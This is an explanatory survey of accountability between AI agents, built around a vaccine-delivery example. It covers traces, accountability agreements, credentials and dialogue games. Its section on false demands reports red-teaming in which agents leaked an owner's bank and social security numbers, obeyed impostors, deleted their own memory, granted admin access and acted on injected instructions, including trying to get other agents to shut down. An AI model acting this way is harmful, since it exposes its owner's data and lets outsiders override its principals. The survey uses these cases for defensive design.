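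Zhu and Pu (2026) in effect tested several projection functions in *TelemetrySuffBench*, though they do not use the term. They generated simple workflows in which an agent has to update a particular record. In the faulty ones, they planted a reference to the wrong record at one of nine components. Nothing looked wrong until several steps later, when the system updated the wrong record and a final check failed. Five language models then read the traces, in full or in reduced form, and tried to find the step where the fault began.

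Three of the reduced forms kept roughly the information that common monitoring standards cover. From these, the models scored between 99.5 and 100 per cent at detecting failures, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. But they found the step where the failure began in at most 0.5 per cent of cases, compared with 33.8 to 97.2 per cent, depending on the model, when they had the full traces. When Zhu and Pu removed only the content of the faulty decision, all five models scored zero.

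Zhu and Pu built the faulty traces in pairs that became identical once the content of the decision was removed, so no reader could have done better than guess. A projection function fails in the same way when it produces the same record for two traces with different true answers. A log of times, statuses and tool names might therefore show the clinic that the delivery failed, but not whether the problem began with the dispatcher's order or the delivery agent's choice of road. The clinic's agent should also be wary of its own reading of such a log. Given detailed records that fitted two different origins, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a single origin every time, although the instructions allowed them to say the evidence was insufficient.

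### The privacy cost of keeping more

An agent that stores everything avoids the risk of a bad projection function. But if a van has orders for six customers, its trace covers all six, and the clinic has standing to ask about only one of them.

Traces also record secrets by accident. *Soei* (2026), which describes a system for recording the work of AI coding agents, reports strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 16 of 45 sessions. The agents had repeated secrets in their messages and passed them into commands. A ledger that filtered the same sessions before storing them contained no such strings and took up about a fifth of the space.

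Filtering afterwards is much harder if the log is meant to reveal tampering. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) explains that such logs link each entry to the others, so deleting one breaks the chain, and that organisations keep them for years. The 30-day window would then protect the supplier from old questions, but its customers' details would stay in the log long after the clinic's right to ask about the delivery had ended.

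The usual remedy is to black out names and other identifiers, but this can remove evidence needed for diagnosis while leaving people identifiable. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested it on invented customer data, with faults such as an agent returning the wrong customer's records. A diagnostic program produced correct output in all 210 faulty runs with the raw traces, but in only 140 after standard redaction, because it could no longer compare the customer in the request with the customer in the records. Even after redaction, a matching program could single out the customer in 225 of 240 runs, because identifiers survived in encoded form.

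Xu and colleagues then stored the result of the comparison in place of the names, so the trace showed only whether the records belonged to the right customer. The diagnostic program again succeeded in all 210 runs, and the matching program identified nobody. The delivery agent could similarly record that the van went first to a customer with a more urgent order, without naming that customer. The clinic would still get an explanation for the delay.

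This would not make the other customer anonymous. In the same experiments, someone who already knew how many records each customer had could identify the customer from the row counts alone in 97 of 240 runs, until the researchers removed certain counters. If the delivery agent recorded that the urgent order was for 4,000 doses, the clinic might easily guess which hospital had placed it. A second, independently written program succeeded in 39 of 42 faulty runs with the stored comparisons and in all 42 with consistent pseudonyms, so a record that is sufficient for one reader may contain slightly too little information for another.

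It may be better to give different readers different extracts from one record. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, suggest that a developer needs the detailed steps, while an outsider affected by an action may need only the action itself, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a way to get it corrected. Current practice seems to favour the developer. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed, 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only one clearly described a way to contest an action. Some companies may have such procedures without describing them publicly.

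### What the trace of a language model would be

Cranefield and colleagues had in mind agents that reason with explicit goals and plans. Such an agent might have a rule for choosing the motorway when traffic is light, and its designer can log whenever the rule does or doesn't apply. A language model has no comparable set of rules. A designer could in principle store all the numbers it computes, but nobody could tell from them who ordered the change of route.

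The text that a model produces while working through a problem looks like a better candidate, but the supplier may not have it. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers who use its reasoning models through its programming interface do not receive the reasoning text. Anthropic's documentation describes the text its customers can see as a summary, with the full reasoning returned only in encrypted form. A supplier could therefore store its agent's reasoning for 30 days and still be unable to answer any questions from it. Even with the full text, the stated reasons might not be the real ones.

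A more practical trace would record the model's inputs and outputs, and the circumstances. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists ten things that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trading agent's decision, including inputs and when they arrived, the version of the model and its instructions, the contents of its memory, human approvals, and records that the agent does not control. None of the studies surveyed in the paper recorded all ten. They most often recorded the agent's own reasoning and confidence, which the paper treats as a claim to be tested, and least often recorded whether the agent repeated its decision when given identical inputs.

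The clinic might use such reruns to find out whether the delivery agent would have sent a warning if the dispatcher had not intervened. Cranefield and colleagues suggest adding similar questions about whether the agent could have done something else. But language models do not reliably repeat a decision, and vendors update the models they host, so a rerun on day 20 might test a different model from the one that handled the delivery.

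If the parties define the trace as inputs, outputs and circumstances, the delivery agent can answer questions about what it knew and did. But for many questions about why it acted, the trace would not prove any answer, so "no answer" would be a valid reply. A supplier that wanted to explain as little as possible could therefore agree to a broad scope and a short deadline, then insist on a narrow definition of the trace. The clinic should examine that definition at least as carefully as the scope.

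### When a question is worth asking

The formula specifies what the delivery agent owes once the clinic's agent asks, but not when asking makes sense. Cranefield and Oren conclude from the example of the taxi driver who estimated 20 to 30 minutes and took 25 that an inquiry should depend on whether performance was adequate, not on whether it was the best possible. Service contracts usually also set minimum levels. If agents compared every result with the best possible one, they would have grounds for an inquiry after almost every task.

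Falling below the threshold is only a reason to consider asking. If a driver estimates 30 minutes and the trip takes 31, few passengers would bother to ask why. A passenger who arrives 31 minutes late has more reason to ask, because they may miss a flight. Suppose asking takes €15 worth of the passenger's time and has a 30 per cent chance of leading to compensation. Asking is worth about €120 if the passenger missed a €400 flight, but only 60 cents if the delay cost €2, in which case the passenger should not ask.

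This calculation leaves out the effects on everyone else. An inquiry may protect later passengers by exposing a bad habit or a faulty map, though Cranefield and Oren warn that estimates of such benefits are often speculative. The inquiry may also take up an ombudsman's or a court's time. An agent that considers only its own gains will ask too rarely when others would benefit. It may also ask too often, because asking takes little effort and the other side has to find the records. One solution could be to charge a small fee for each question, which the account-giver refunds if the answer reveals a breach.

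The threshold is easy to state when only time matters, but harder when a delivery has to be both punctual and cold. If the clinic's agent combined the two into one score, an early arrival could make up for vaccine that got warm, so a separate minimum for each would be safer. The two agents may also have different information. The clinic's agent might expect a one-hour journey because it doesn't know about roadworks that the delivery agent had to plan around.

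An account-giver could also blame bad luck for every failure. Cranefield and Oren suggest comparing its conduct with best practice. A council that maintains its storm drains for a flood expected once in 20 years can defend itself after a once-in-a-century flood if other councils do the same. A supplier could likewise defend a van with two hours of backup cooling if that were normal in the trade. But there is often no established practice for software agents.

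Thresholds also need to change as the parties learn what is achievable, but the clinic's agent could easily do harm by changing them too quickly. If it moved the threshold to 13:00 after one delivery at that time, the supplier would have a good reason never to arrive early again. It would be better to leave the threshold at 14:00 until the contract comes up for renewal.

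## Agreements about who answers to whom, in organisations and between strangers

The delivery agent can tell the clinic only what it knows. If a depot loaded the van late, the reason is in the depot's records, and a duty to reply within 15 minutes does not give the delivery agent access to them. Computer scientists at the University of Turin have worked on this problem since at least 2016. They design organisations of agents in which questions reach an agent that can answer them and reports of failures reach one that can fix them.

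*Robustness based on Accountability in Multiagent Organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) puts less emphasis on penalties. It gives the example of an agent that cannot deliver a parcel because a fallen tree blocks the only road. Fining the agent would not clear the road, but its account of the problem could reach another agent that can deal with the tree.

### What an agent accepts when it joins

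Many platforms for building groups of agents let a designer split a large goal into smaller ones and assign these to roles. An agent that takes on a role may later receive a goal that it did not know about and has no plan for. If it fails, it is hard to say whose failure that is. The agent had no means of succeeding, and the organisation had no means of knowing what the agent could do. To avoid this, Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, propose ADOPT, a protocol for joining an organisation. It follows five principles:

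1. All dealings for which agents may have to answer take place within one organisation.
2. An agent can join only by taking a role that the organisation defines.
3. Before taking a role, the agent must know all the powers that come with it.
4. An agent answers only for goals that it has explicitly accepted.
5. An agent may state what it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation may accept or reject those terms.

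Baldoni and colleagues consider these principles necessary for accountability but not sufficient. They also use an example to show how hard it can be to decide who is accountable when something goes wrong. Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in some old walls and Alice to paint them white. Nobody has told Bob what colour of filler to use, so he finishes an open tin of dark filler, and Alice now needs twice as much paint as she expected. Under ADOPT's fifth principle, Alice could have made a light surface a condition of taking the job, but she would have had to anticipate the problem, and most bricklayers use white filler.

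The protocol records each side's promises as commitments. Suppose the supplier's organisation asks the delivery agent to deliver the vaccine by 14:00, and the agent offers to do so if the van is ready by 12:00. Once the organisation has accepted these terms and requested the delivery, and the agent has agreed, two commitments are in force:

- The organisation owes the agent a van that is ready by 12:00.
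- If the van is ready by then, the agent owes the organisation a delivery by 14:00.

If the depot finishes loading at 12:40, the organisation has violated its commitment and the agent's commitment expires. If the van is ready on time and the vaccine still arrives late, the agent has to answer for the delay. The agent could have declined the goal when the organisation proposed it, without breaking any promise. Once the organisation has accepted the agent's terms and made the request, the agent would violate its earlier commitment to agree if it refused.

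The agent's own message that it has achieved the goal formally satisfies its commitment, so the supplier would be wiser to require a receipt from the clinic.

An agent that asks for too little also takes a risk. By stating its terms, it has declared the goal possible on those terms, so it has to answer if the goal turns out to be impossible. This discourages careless promises but gives agents a reason to attach long lists of conditions to every job.

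Under a further rule, an agent that fails must answer for the unfinished goals of any agents waiting for it, as well as its own. This is harder to reconcile with the fourth principle, because the agent never accepted those other goals. Baldoni and colleagues limit the rule to consequences that follow from the agent's known place in the sequence. The rule is fair if the agent could see, when it accepted the job, who would be waiting for it. Otherwise the agent must again answer for goals it didn't know about, which ADOPT was supposed to prevent.

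The first principle also excludes the clinic, because it is not part of the supplier's organisation. ADOPT can settle what the delivery agent owes the supplier, but the clinic would have standing under the protocol only if it and the supplier both joined something larger, such as a marketplace.

### The right to ask and the means to answer

In their later work, the Turin researchers write the right to ask as an accountability agreement:

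AA(x, y, r, u)

Here x is the account-giver, y is the account-taker, r is a condition and u is a process, such as loading, driving and delivering. Once r has occurred, y may ask x for an account of u, and x must provide one. If r becomes impossible, the agreement lapses. The agreement does not oblige x to carry out u, so a manager can be the account-giver for work others do.

The answerability formula sets limits on questions and replies between two agents. An accountability agreement is vaguer about those limits, but it adds a requirement for the account-giver, x. According to Baldoni and colleagues, x must have control over u and must know what happened in it, if necessary by relying on other agents. Without this requirement, a supplier could name its receptionist as the account-giver for a broken refrigeration unit, and the clinic would have the right to question someone who couldn't explain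 what went wrong.

To rule this out, the designer first makes some agent responsible for every step of the process. An agent can then account for a step if it is responsible for that step, or if it has an agreement that lets it ask another agent who is responsible or can ask someone else in turn. Baldoni and colleagues call an account "sound" if it comes from an agent in such a position. That term is too strong, because the arrangement ensures that the account-giver can find out what happened but doesn't stop it from lying.

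Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in multi-agent organizations*, give these agreements a life cycle. An agreement is inactive until r occurs, then ready. When the account-taker asks for an account, the agreement becomes engaged and the account-giver is obliged to provide one. When the account arrives, the agreement returns to ready, so the account-taker may ask again. Two agents should end their dealings only when the agreement is inactive or ready, because no request is then unanswered.

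A badly chosen r can let an agent avoid explaining itself. If a contract allowed the clinic to ask about a delay only "once the supplier has recorded it", a supplier that never recorded delays would never have to explain one. Baldoni and colleagues note that whether the agents control r depends on the setting. Between parties with opposed interests, r should be an event that the account-taker can observe, such as 14:00 passing without a delivery.

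### A yoghurt cup that stays empty

To know whether a process has gone wrong, and whether r has occurred, a program has to keep track of progress. Baldoni and colleagues do this for an automated yoghurt line. A robotic arm puts a cup on a conveyor belt while a filler gets into position. The filler then fills the cup, and a packager puts the lid on:

production = (takeCup ∧ enableFiller) · fillCup · putLid

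The sign ∧ means that both things must happen, in either order. The dot means that the left side must happen before the right side. The sign ∨ means that at least one of two things must happen.

Each event also has an opposite. The opposite of fillCup, written here as ¬fillCup, is the event that filling the cup has failed. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues explained in *Accountability and Agents for Engineering Business Processes* (2019) that a missed deadline can count as such an event, so the system doesn't have to wait forever for a cup.

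The method for tracking progress is residuation, which they take from earlier work by Singh. The residual u/e is what remains to be done of process u after event e. If everything is done, ⊤ remains. If the process can no longer succeed, 0 remains. The yoghurt line uses these rules:

- (e · rest)/e = rest. When the next step happens, one crosses it off.
- (e · rest)/¬e = 0. When the next step fails, the process has failed.
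- (d · rest)/e = 0 if e belongs to the rest. A step that happens too early also ruins the process, as when the lid goes on before the yoghurt goes in.
- u/e = u if neither e nor its opposite appears in u. Unrelated events change nothing.
- (u ∧ v)/e = (u/e) ∧ (v/e), and likewise for ∨. One works out separately what remains on each side.

To apply these rules to the first step, we can read the yoghurt line as two requirements that must both hold: takeCup · fillCup · putLid and enableFiller · fillCup · putLid. Once the arm has placed the cup, the first shrinks to fillCup · putLid. The second already includes that sequence, so only the second remains. In a choice written with ∨, a side that has become 0 drops out.

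In the paper's example of a failure, the stock runs out at the lid stage. The same rules apply when the filler fails to fill a cup. The middle column of the table shows the original process. The last column shows a version in which the designer has added a recovery, discardCup, for that failure.

| Event | What remains of the original process | What remains with the recovery added |
|---|---|---|
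| Start | (takeCup ∧ enableFiller) · fillCup · putLid | production ∨ (¬fillCup · discardCup) |
| takeCup | enableFiller · fillCup · putLid | (enableFiller · fillCup · putLid) ∨ (¬fillCup · discardCup) |
| enableFiller | fillCup · putLid | (fillCup · putLid) ∨ (¬fillCup · discardCup) |
| ¬fillCup | 0 | discardCup |
| discardCup | 0 | ⊤ |

In this theory, an account is a sequence of events relevant to the process. Here the full account is (takeCup, enableFiller, ¬fillCup). These events reduce the original process to 0, which proves that something has gone wrong. The filler is responsible only for filling, so it would contribute the single event ¬fillCup.

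The account goes to a supervisor, the agent responsible for the whole process, including recovery. Another norm requires the account-taker to carry out the recovery if the designer has provided one for that account. The supervisor must therefore discard the cup, but may decide how. If a user's agent asks the supervisor about production, the supervisor can pass on what the filler reported.

Reaching ⊤ means only that the process ended in a way the designer considers acceptable, even though in this case there is no yoghurt. The designer also has to foresee and prepare for each kind of failure, and because a recovery can fail too, it may need its own recovery. Baldoni and colleagues accept that the designer has to stop somewhere.

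Such an account also leaves out the cause. The event ¬fillCup does not show whether the nozzle was blocked or the tank was empty, and the supervisor would probably respond differently to each. The formal theory identifies where the process broke, which is useful in a long process, but a list of steps that did and did not happen does not fully answer the clinic's "why".

### Accounts that pass along a chain

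People are often in the supervisor's position. Baldoni and colleagues describe a bakery whose owner, Harold, has to answer customers' questions about bread he does not bake. Mike kneads the dough, Bart heats the oven and bakes, and Sheila sells the bread. Harold can account for the whole process because he can ask the person responsible for each part and combine their answers.

Sheila has a different problem because the price she sets depends on flour she never sees. Under two agreements, Bart may ask Mike about the kneading at any time, and Sheila may ask Bart about the bread once the owner has authorised her. When she asks, Bart learns from Mike that the flour was organic and tells her, so she can set the price accordingly. An account can therefore be useful even when nothing has gone wrong.

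Baldoni and colleagues call this a feedback chain. Each agent in the chain takes an account from the agent below it and gives one to the agent above, and the subject becomes narrower further down the chain. They prove that if every step has a responsible agent and the agreements fit together in the required way, a chain leads from the whole process to each of its parts.

One puzzling condition in their definition requires that whenever a lower link is active, the link above it must be active too. Their own bakery example breaks this rule, because Bart may question Mike even when Sheila is not authorised to question Bart. The bakery's arrangement makes more sense than the rule. Sheila needs the reverse guarantee, that whenever she may question Bart, he may question Mike.

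Each party in a chain may question only those it has an agreement with. Sheila has no agreement with Mike, so she depends on Bart to ask him and to pass on the answer faithfully. This protects Mike from questions by everyone who buys a loaf. It also lets Bart withhold both details that are none of Sheila's business and mistakes of his own.

Chains can also be slow. In the customer-support process that Baldoni and colleagues examine, a problem may go from the customer to an account manager, then to two levels of support and finally to a software developer. If one level does not reply, the level above may wait indefinitely. They address this by giving every agent that accepts a responsibility two kinds of plan, one for doing the job and one for sending an explanation up the chain if the job fails.

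Deadlines need similar care. Suppose the clinic's agent asks about the late loading at 10:00, and the delivery agent has 15 minutes to answer. It asks the depot at 10:01. If the depot also has 15 minutes, it can reply on time at 10:16, a minute after the delivery agent's own deadline. Each link needs a shorter deadline than the link above it, so in a long chain, either the agents at the bottom must reply very quickly or the account-taker at the top must allow more time.

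### The agreements as working programs

The Turin researchers have built accountability agreements into JaCaMo, a platform for programming organisations of agents. The designer fills in an "account template" that specifies when an agent may ask for an account, what the account must contain and, optionally, which repair should follow. The platform turns the agreement into norms and issues obligations to the agents concerned.

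*Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a factory cell in which five robots forge metal plates. A rotary robot moves the plates between the other machines and is the account-taker in all three of the paper's examples.

| Problem | When the rotary robot may ask | What the account contains | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
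| New plates are late | At any time | The number of plates left | Slower production if ten or fewer remain |
| The lifting table fails to rise | After the failure | The number of the motor that stopped | A repair appointment |
| The press slows down because a person is near | After a warning | A code for the reason and the person's position | An emergency stop if the person is too close |

The template fixes only the general response. The rotary robot's own program runs the cell at 70 per cent of its normal speed if at least five plates remain, at 30 per cent if two to four remain, and stops it if fewer remain. Another programmer could choose differently without changing the agreement.

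The 2022 paper has an example close to the vaccine case. Two truck drivers carry goods to the same place. They have the same role, and neither is the other's boss. Under one agreement, if a driver is late, the other may ask why, and the late driver must give the reason and the roads affected so that the other can avoid them. A similar agreement lets a driver ask a colleague who arrived early about the route.

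In some cases an agent must explain a failure without being asked. When a company fails to prepare a building site, the platform automatically obliges it to send an error code to the project's engineer. If the site has flooded, the engineer removes the water. If the company has found archaeological remains, the engineer removes them and the company tries again. This serves the project's goal, but in many countries an archaeologist or a public authority would want a say in this, and the agreement gives neither the right to ask for an explanation.

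JaCaMo also handles requests from agents that have no standing. One norm makes a request fail if its condition does not hold, and another makes it fail if the requesting agent has not taken on asking as one of its duties. An unauthorised request therefore never creates an obligation, and the account-giver does not have to judge who is asking. The examples show that programmers can implement these agreements, but do not measure how much more reliable the agreements make a system.

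### Proving standing to a stranger

Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal assumes an organisation. An open system may have no platform that knows every agent's role and stops improper requests, so the supplier's delivery agent may receive a message like this: "I act for the clinic. Why was order 88 late?"

The supplier can check its copy of the contract to see whether it owes the clinic an explanation of order 88. But it also needs proof that the sender acts for the clinic.

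Current protocols provide some of what such agreements need. Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different companies could work together. In version 0.3, released that July, each agent published a card listing its skills and the login methods it accepted. Other agents could send it tasks, which moved through states such as "working", "completed", "failed" and "rejected". The clinic's agent could send its question as a task, and the delivery agent could reject it. But that version had no message type for demanding an explanation, no field for the norm behind the demand, and no standard way to distinguish "you are not entitled to ask" from "I do not do that kind of work". Two companies could agree on an extension that added these.

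Research on identity comes closer to giving agents a way to prove standing. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which links an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which lets the agent do certain things for a limited time. The owner issues an unforgeable credential that names the agent. In the paper's example, Alice allows her agent to trade up to $50,000 between two set times.

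The clinic could issue a similar credential that allows its agent to ask about the timing and temperature of order 88. The credential would show that the agent acts for the clinic, but not that the supplier owes the clinic anything.

If a clinic gives its agent a credential for buying vaccine, that credential might sensibly expire when the vaccine arrives, but that is when questions about the delivery begin. The clinic should therefore give the agent separate permissions for buying and for asking questions, and the permission to ask should last as long as the contract allows questions.

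Other proposals focus on the relationship between an agent that delegates a task and the agent that accepts it. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, from Google DeepMind, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that delegating a task should include transferring authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and boundaries. Their framework covers people as well as agents, and they hope it will inform future protocols. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) proposes a formal way to distribute errors among the agents in a delegation chain. It also mentions the LLM Delegate Protocol, which distinguishes an identity that someone has vouched for from one that an agent merely claims, and sorts failures into types. A failure type could serve as a simple account, like the error code from the building site.

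These ideas fit the supplier, its delivery agent and any carrier that the agent hires. They fit the clinic less well, because it buys a result from the supplier and does not direct the work. Suppose the supplier hires a carrier, and the carrier hires the depot. The clinic's contract is only with the supplier. If the carrier never obliged the depot to answer questions, the supplier may have to tell the clinic that it does not know why the van left late. The clinic can prevent this only before it buys, by insisting that the supplier put a duty to answer into every contract further down.

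An agent also needs a proper way to refuse. The account-giver might reply that it does not recognise the sender's authority, that the question is out of scope, or that the condition for asking has not yet occurred. An honest account-taker can then send a better credential, ask a narrower question or wait. But an impostor can also learn from a precise refusal. "You are not the customer for order 88" confirms that order 88 exists, and a rival could try every number to learn how many orders the supplier has. A reasonable compromise is to give every unidentified sender the same short refusal and explain further only to those who have proved whom they represent.

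### False demands for confidential data

A norm that agents must answer questions also gives impostors a new way to obtain secrets. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen, describing an experiment in which twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and had their own email accounts, file storage and access to the chat service Discord. The researchers looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often they occur.

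An agent called Jarvis managed the mailbox of its owner, Danny. A researcher who was not the owner said he was working on an urgent project and asked for a list of recent emails. Jarvis listed six. The researcher then asked for their contents, and Jarvis sent him an email containing Danny's social security and bank account numbers. Jarvis had refused a direct request for the social security number, but it did not detect that sending the whole email would reveal it.

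The researcher then asked Jarvis to check whether it had left anything out. Jarvis returned a full list of 18 conversations, including another sensitive one, and explained why its first list had been shorter. A careful agent with standing to demand an account should ask for such a check because it makes the account more complete, but an impostor can make the same request to get more information leaked.

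In another case, a researcher pressured an agent called Ash by making a false accusation and claiming that time was running out. Ash sent him the senders and subjects of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine.

Agents should not become suspicious of messages just because they are urgent or critical, since a clinic whose vaccine is spoiling would send such messages too. Agents are better protected if they check the requester's standing before looking at the content, and then limit the answer to the agreed scope, however reasonable the request for more sounds. If the delivery agent's answering program can read only the records of order 88, no request can make it send the others.

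Checking standing once may not be enough. When a researcher changed his Discord name to that of Ash's owner, Ash detected that the user number was different and refused to obey. But when the same person opened a new private channel, Ash accepted the false name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the impostor administrative access. An agent should therefore tie standing to a credential that it can check again in every conversation, never to a name.

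An agent that is too strict about identity can lock out its real owner. A researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and saying that a thief had taken over his accounts. Both agents correctly refused to believe him, but they checked his story by asking whoever was using the Discord account he said was stolen. A thief in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer. Shapira and colleagues point out that the agents also rejected every other kind of proof he offered, so an owner who really had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain access. A clinic that loses its credentials could likewise be unable to ask about its own order, unless the contract names a person at the supplier who can restore its access.

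### Demands that an agent mistakes for instructions

A demand for an explanation should produce only an explanation. An agent built on a language model may instead do whatever it infers the sender wants. If a clinic's agent asks a delivery agent "Why didn't you take the northern road?", the delivery agent might turn the van round to take it.

A language model receives its owner's instructions and everyone else's messages as one stream of text. Shapira and colleagues argue that this makes the two fundamentally indistinguishable to the model, so better engineering cannot simply remove this weakness. They add that the agents had no reliable picture of whom they served or what they owed to everyone else, and tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent.

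Ash, for example, published a post that named six researchers without their consent, and one of them, Alex, complained. Alex had good grounds to ask for an explanation and for the name to be removed. Ash offered at once to remove it, but Alex rejected the offer and kept asking for more. Ash handed over the full document, deleted the researchers' details from its memory files, showed Alex what it had deleted, and agreed to leave the server. It then refused to respond to people who had nothing to do with the complaint. It stayed on the server only because its owner stepped in.

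Checking Alex's identity would not have helped, because Alex did have standing to demand an explanation. Ash needed to see that a person can be entitled to an explanation without being entitled to give orders. ADOPT is useful here even outside an organisation, because an agent that answers only for goals it has accepted has a reason to treat "leave the server" as a proposal it may decline.

The document that sets the norms also needs protection. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to store a link to it in Ash's memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added special days with their own rules. On one of these days, Ash tried to get other agents to shut themselves down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. If the clinic and the supplier keep their accountability agreement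 in a file that either can edit, the clinic's agent could widen its own scope, and the agreement would then seem to oblige the delivery agent to answer. Both sides should therefore sign a fixed version, and neither agent should accept a change made by the other side alone.

The agents recognised some of the tricks. One rejected more than 14 variations of messages with fake administrator tags, noting that such tags do not give anyone authority. Doug warned Mira that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to both of them, and Mira became more careful. But a supplier with thousands of deliveries cannot rely on its agents to recognise every trick.

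The supplier can instead limit what a question can cause. It could use one program to drive the van and another, with no control over the van, to answer questions. A message with a hidden command to change the route would then reach a program that cannot change it. The clinic needs the same protection when it reads the reply, which could contain a sentence such as "Approve payment for this order" that the clinic's agent might obey.

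JaCaMo's templates avoid most of this danger because they allow so little free-form language. The rotary robot asks for the remaining stock by triggering a fixed request, and the answer is a number. Neither can carry a hidden command, and the robot learns nothing about the factory's other business from the number. The clinic could use templates like these for arrival times, temperatures and error codes. It would still need ordinary language to ask why nobody warned it, because a template's designer has to know in advance what kinds of answer are possible.

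## Questions, answers and whether the answers can be believed

When the clinic's agent asks why nobody warned the clinic, one reply will rarely settle the matter. The delivery agent might answer that the dispatcher handles warnings, and the clinic's agent would then ask whether the dispatcher knew about the 14:00 deadline. The two agents need rules for what each may say next and when the exchange ends.

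Researchers call a set of such rules a dialogue game. *Dialogue Games for Agent Argumentation* (McBurney and Parsons, 2009) traces the study of these games back at least to Aristotle. Dialogue games need not have payoffs or a winner, unlike the games economists study. Computer scientists adopted them partly because general-purpose agent languages let an agent send almost any message at any point, which makes conversations hard to plan.

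### Moves, turns and endings

*Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) lists six moves common in this research. The examples here are about the vaccine's temperature.

| Move | Example | Effect on the speaker's commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the vaccine stay below 8 °C? | None |
| Claim | It stayed below 8 °C | Adds the claim |
| Challenge | Why do you think so? | None |
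| Justify | The sensor never read above 5 °C | Adds the reason |
| Concede | I accept that the sensor never read above 5 °C | Adds the statement |
| Withdraw | I no longer claim that it stayed below 8 °C | Removes the claim |

Here, a commitment is a public statement that the speaker has not withdrawn, not a promise like the supplier's to deliver by 14:00. The agents keep these statements in a shared record called a commitment store. If the delivery agent says that no alarm went off and later says that it ignored one, the clinic's agent can point to the contradiction. The rules may forbid the later claim until the delivery agent withdraws the earlier one.

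The commitment store does not show what either agent believes. Prakken gives the example of a defendant who knows he is guilty but defends his innocence in court. A delivery agent that tells a consistent false story would pass every check against the store.

The clinic's agent can attack a justification in two ways, which researchers call rebutting and undercutting. It can rebut the justification by arguing for the opposite conclusion, for example by pointing out that a heat-sensitive label on the box turned red. Or it can undercut the justification by arguing that the reason does not support the conclusion, perhaps because the sensor was next to the cooling unit and not in the box. An account-taker with no records of its own can often still undercut, because it only needs to find a gap in the other side's reasoning.

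Some games have strict turns, while FIPA ACL, a standard language for agents, lets anyone speak at any time. A game ends when no permitted move remains. This could take a long time if the clinic's agent may answer every reason with another "why?", so the designer has to limit the challenges. The designer can forbid agents to repeat a move, or fix some facts at the start. Prakken calls these facts the context. For example, the two agents could agree not to dispute the text of the contract or the time of payment.

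### Six kinds of conversation

The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types, which McBurney and Parsons summarise:

- In information-seeking, one side asks for something that it thinks the other knows.
- In inquiry, the participants work together on a question that none of them can answer alone.
- In persuasion, one side tries to get the other to accept a claim.
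- In negotiation, they bargain over something scarce.
- In deliberation, they decide together what to do.
- In a quarrel, they air their grievances.

A demand for an account usually passes through several of these kinds of dialogue. The clinic's agent starts by seeking information about the delay. If it doubts that the dispatcher's instruction was a good enough reason, the conversation becomes persuasion. Deciding how to prevent the next delay is deliberation, and settling the amount of a refund is negotiation.

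Much of the formal work concerns persuasion, which suits only part of the exchange. In Prakken's scheme for two parties, one side can win only if the other loses, and the winner must not have changed its position. But if the delivery agent convinces the clinic's agent that the delay was excusable, the clinic has lost nothing, because it asked in order to find out. An agent that plays to win might keep challenging a good explanation because accepting it would count as a defeat.

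An agent can also avoid answering by switching to another type of dialogue. The delivery agent might respond to the first difficult question by offering 10 per cent off the next order. McBurney and Parsons point out that participants can enter a negotiation with hidden aims, such as delaying a deal or collecting information. The rules could require the delivery agent to answer any open question before it makes an offer. They should also specify whether a statement made while bargaining still counts when the agents return to the facts. If it does, the clinic may treat a supplier's refund offer as an admission, even if the supplier made it to keep a customer.

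### How a rule-based agent answers "why?"

BDI (belief, desire, intention) agents have explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Each plan has a series of steps and a condition that must be true before the agent can use it.

Winikoff (2017), in *Debugging Agent Programs with "Why?" Questions*, starts from a simple principle. An explanation for an action is an earlier point at which something else could have happened, and the agent would then not have taken the action. If the clinic's agent asks why the delivery agent took the ring road, a full answer has four parts:

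- The agent had received the goal of reaching the clinic.
- The condition of its ring-road plan was true.
- Any plans that it would have tried first did not apply, or had failed.
- The earlier steps of the ring-road plan had succeeded.

The clinic's agent can then ask "why?" about any of these parts, and again about each answer, until the answer is that somebody gave the other agent the goal.

Winikoff demonstrates the method on a program that has to deliver a red, a yellow and a blue block in that order. While already holding a blue block, the program tries to pick up another one and fails. The programmer asks why it tried, and the program answers that it knew of a blue block, needed blue next and was not holding that block. The programmer then asks why it believed that it was not holding that block, and learns that this had been true since the start. The programmer now sees that the condition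 should have been that the program was holding no block at all.

Every answer in this example is true, but none identifies the mistake, because the program could report its rule but not detect that the rule was wrong. Similarly, a delivery agent might truthfully answer that it warns customers only about delays of more than three hours. The clinic's agent would have to recognise that this is a bad rule for vaccine deliveries.

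"Why not?" questions are harder to answer. If the clinic's agent asks why the delivery agent did not send a warning, either the plan that included the warning did not apply, it failed before reaching that step, or another plan succeeded first. The delivery agent can find the right answer in its trace. But if the clinic's agent asks why the delivery agent did not believe that the van would be late, the reason may be something that never happened. Perhaps the delivery agent never checked the traffic, or the depot never reported the late loading. Winikoff calls such answers speculative, because many different events could have produced the missing belief, and suggests giving them mainly on request.

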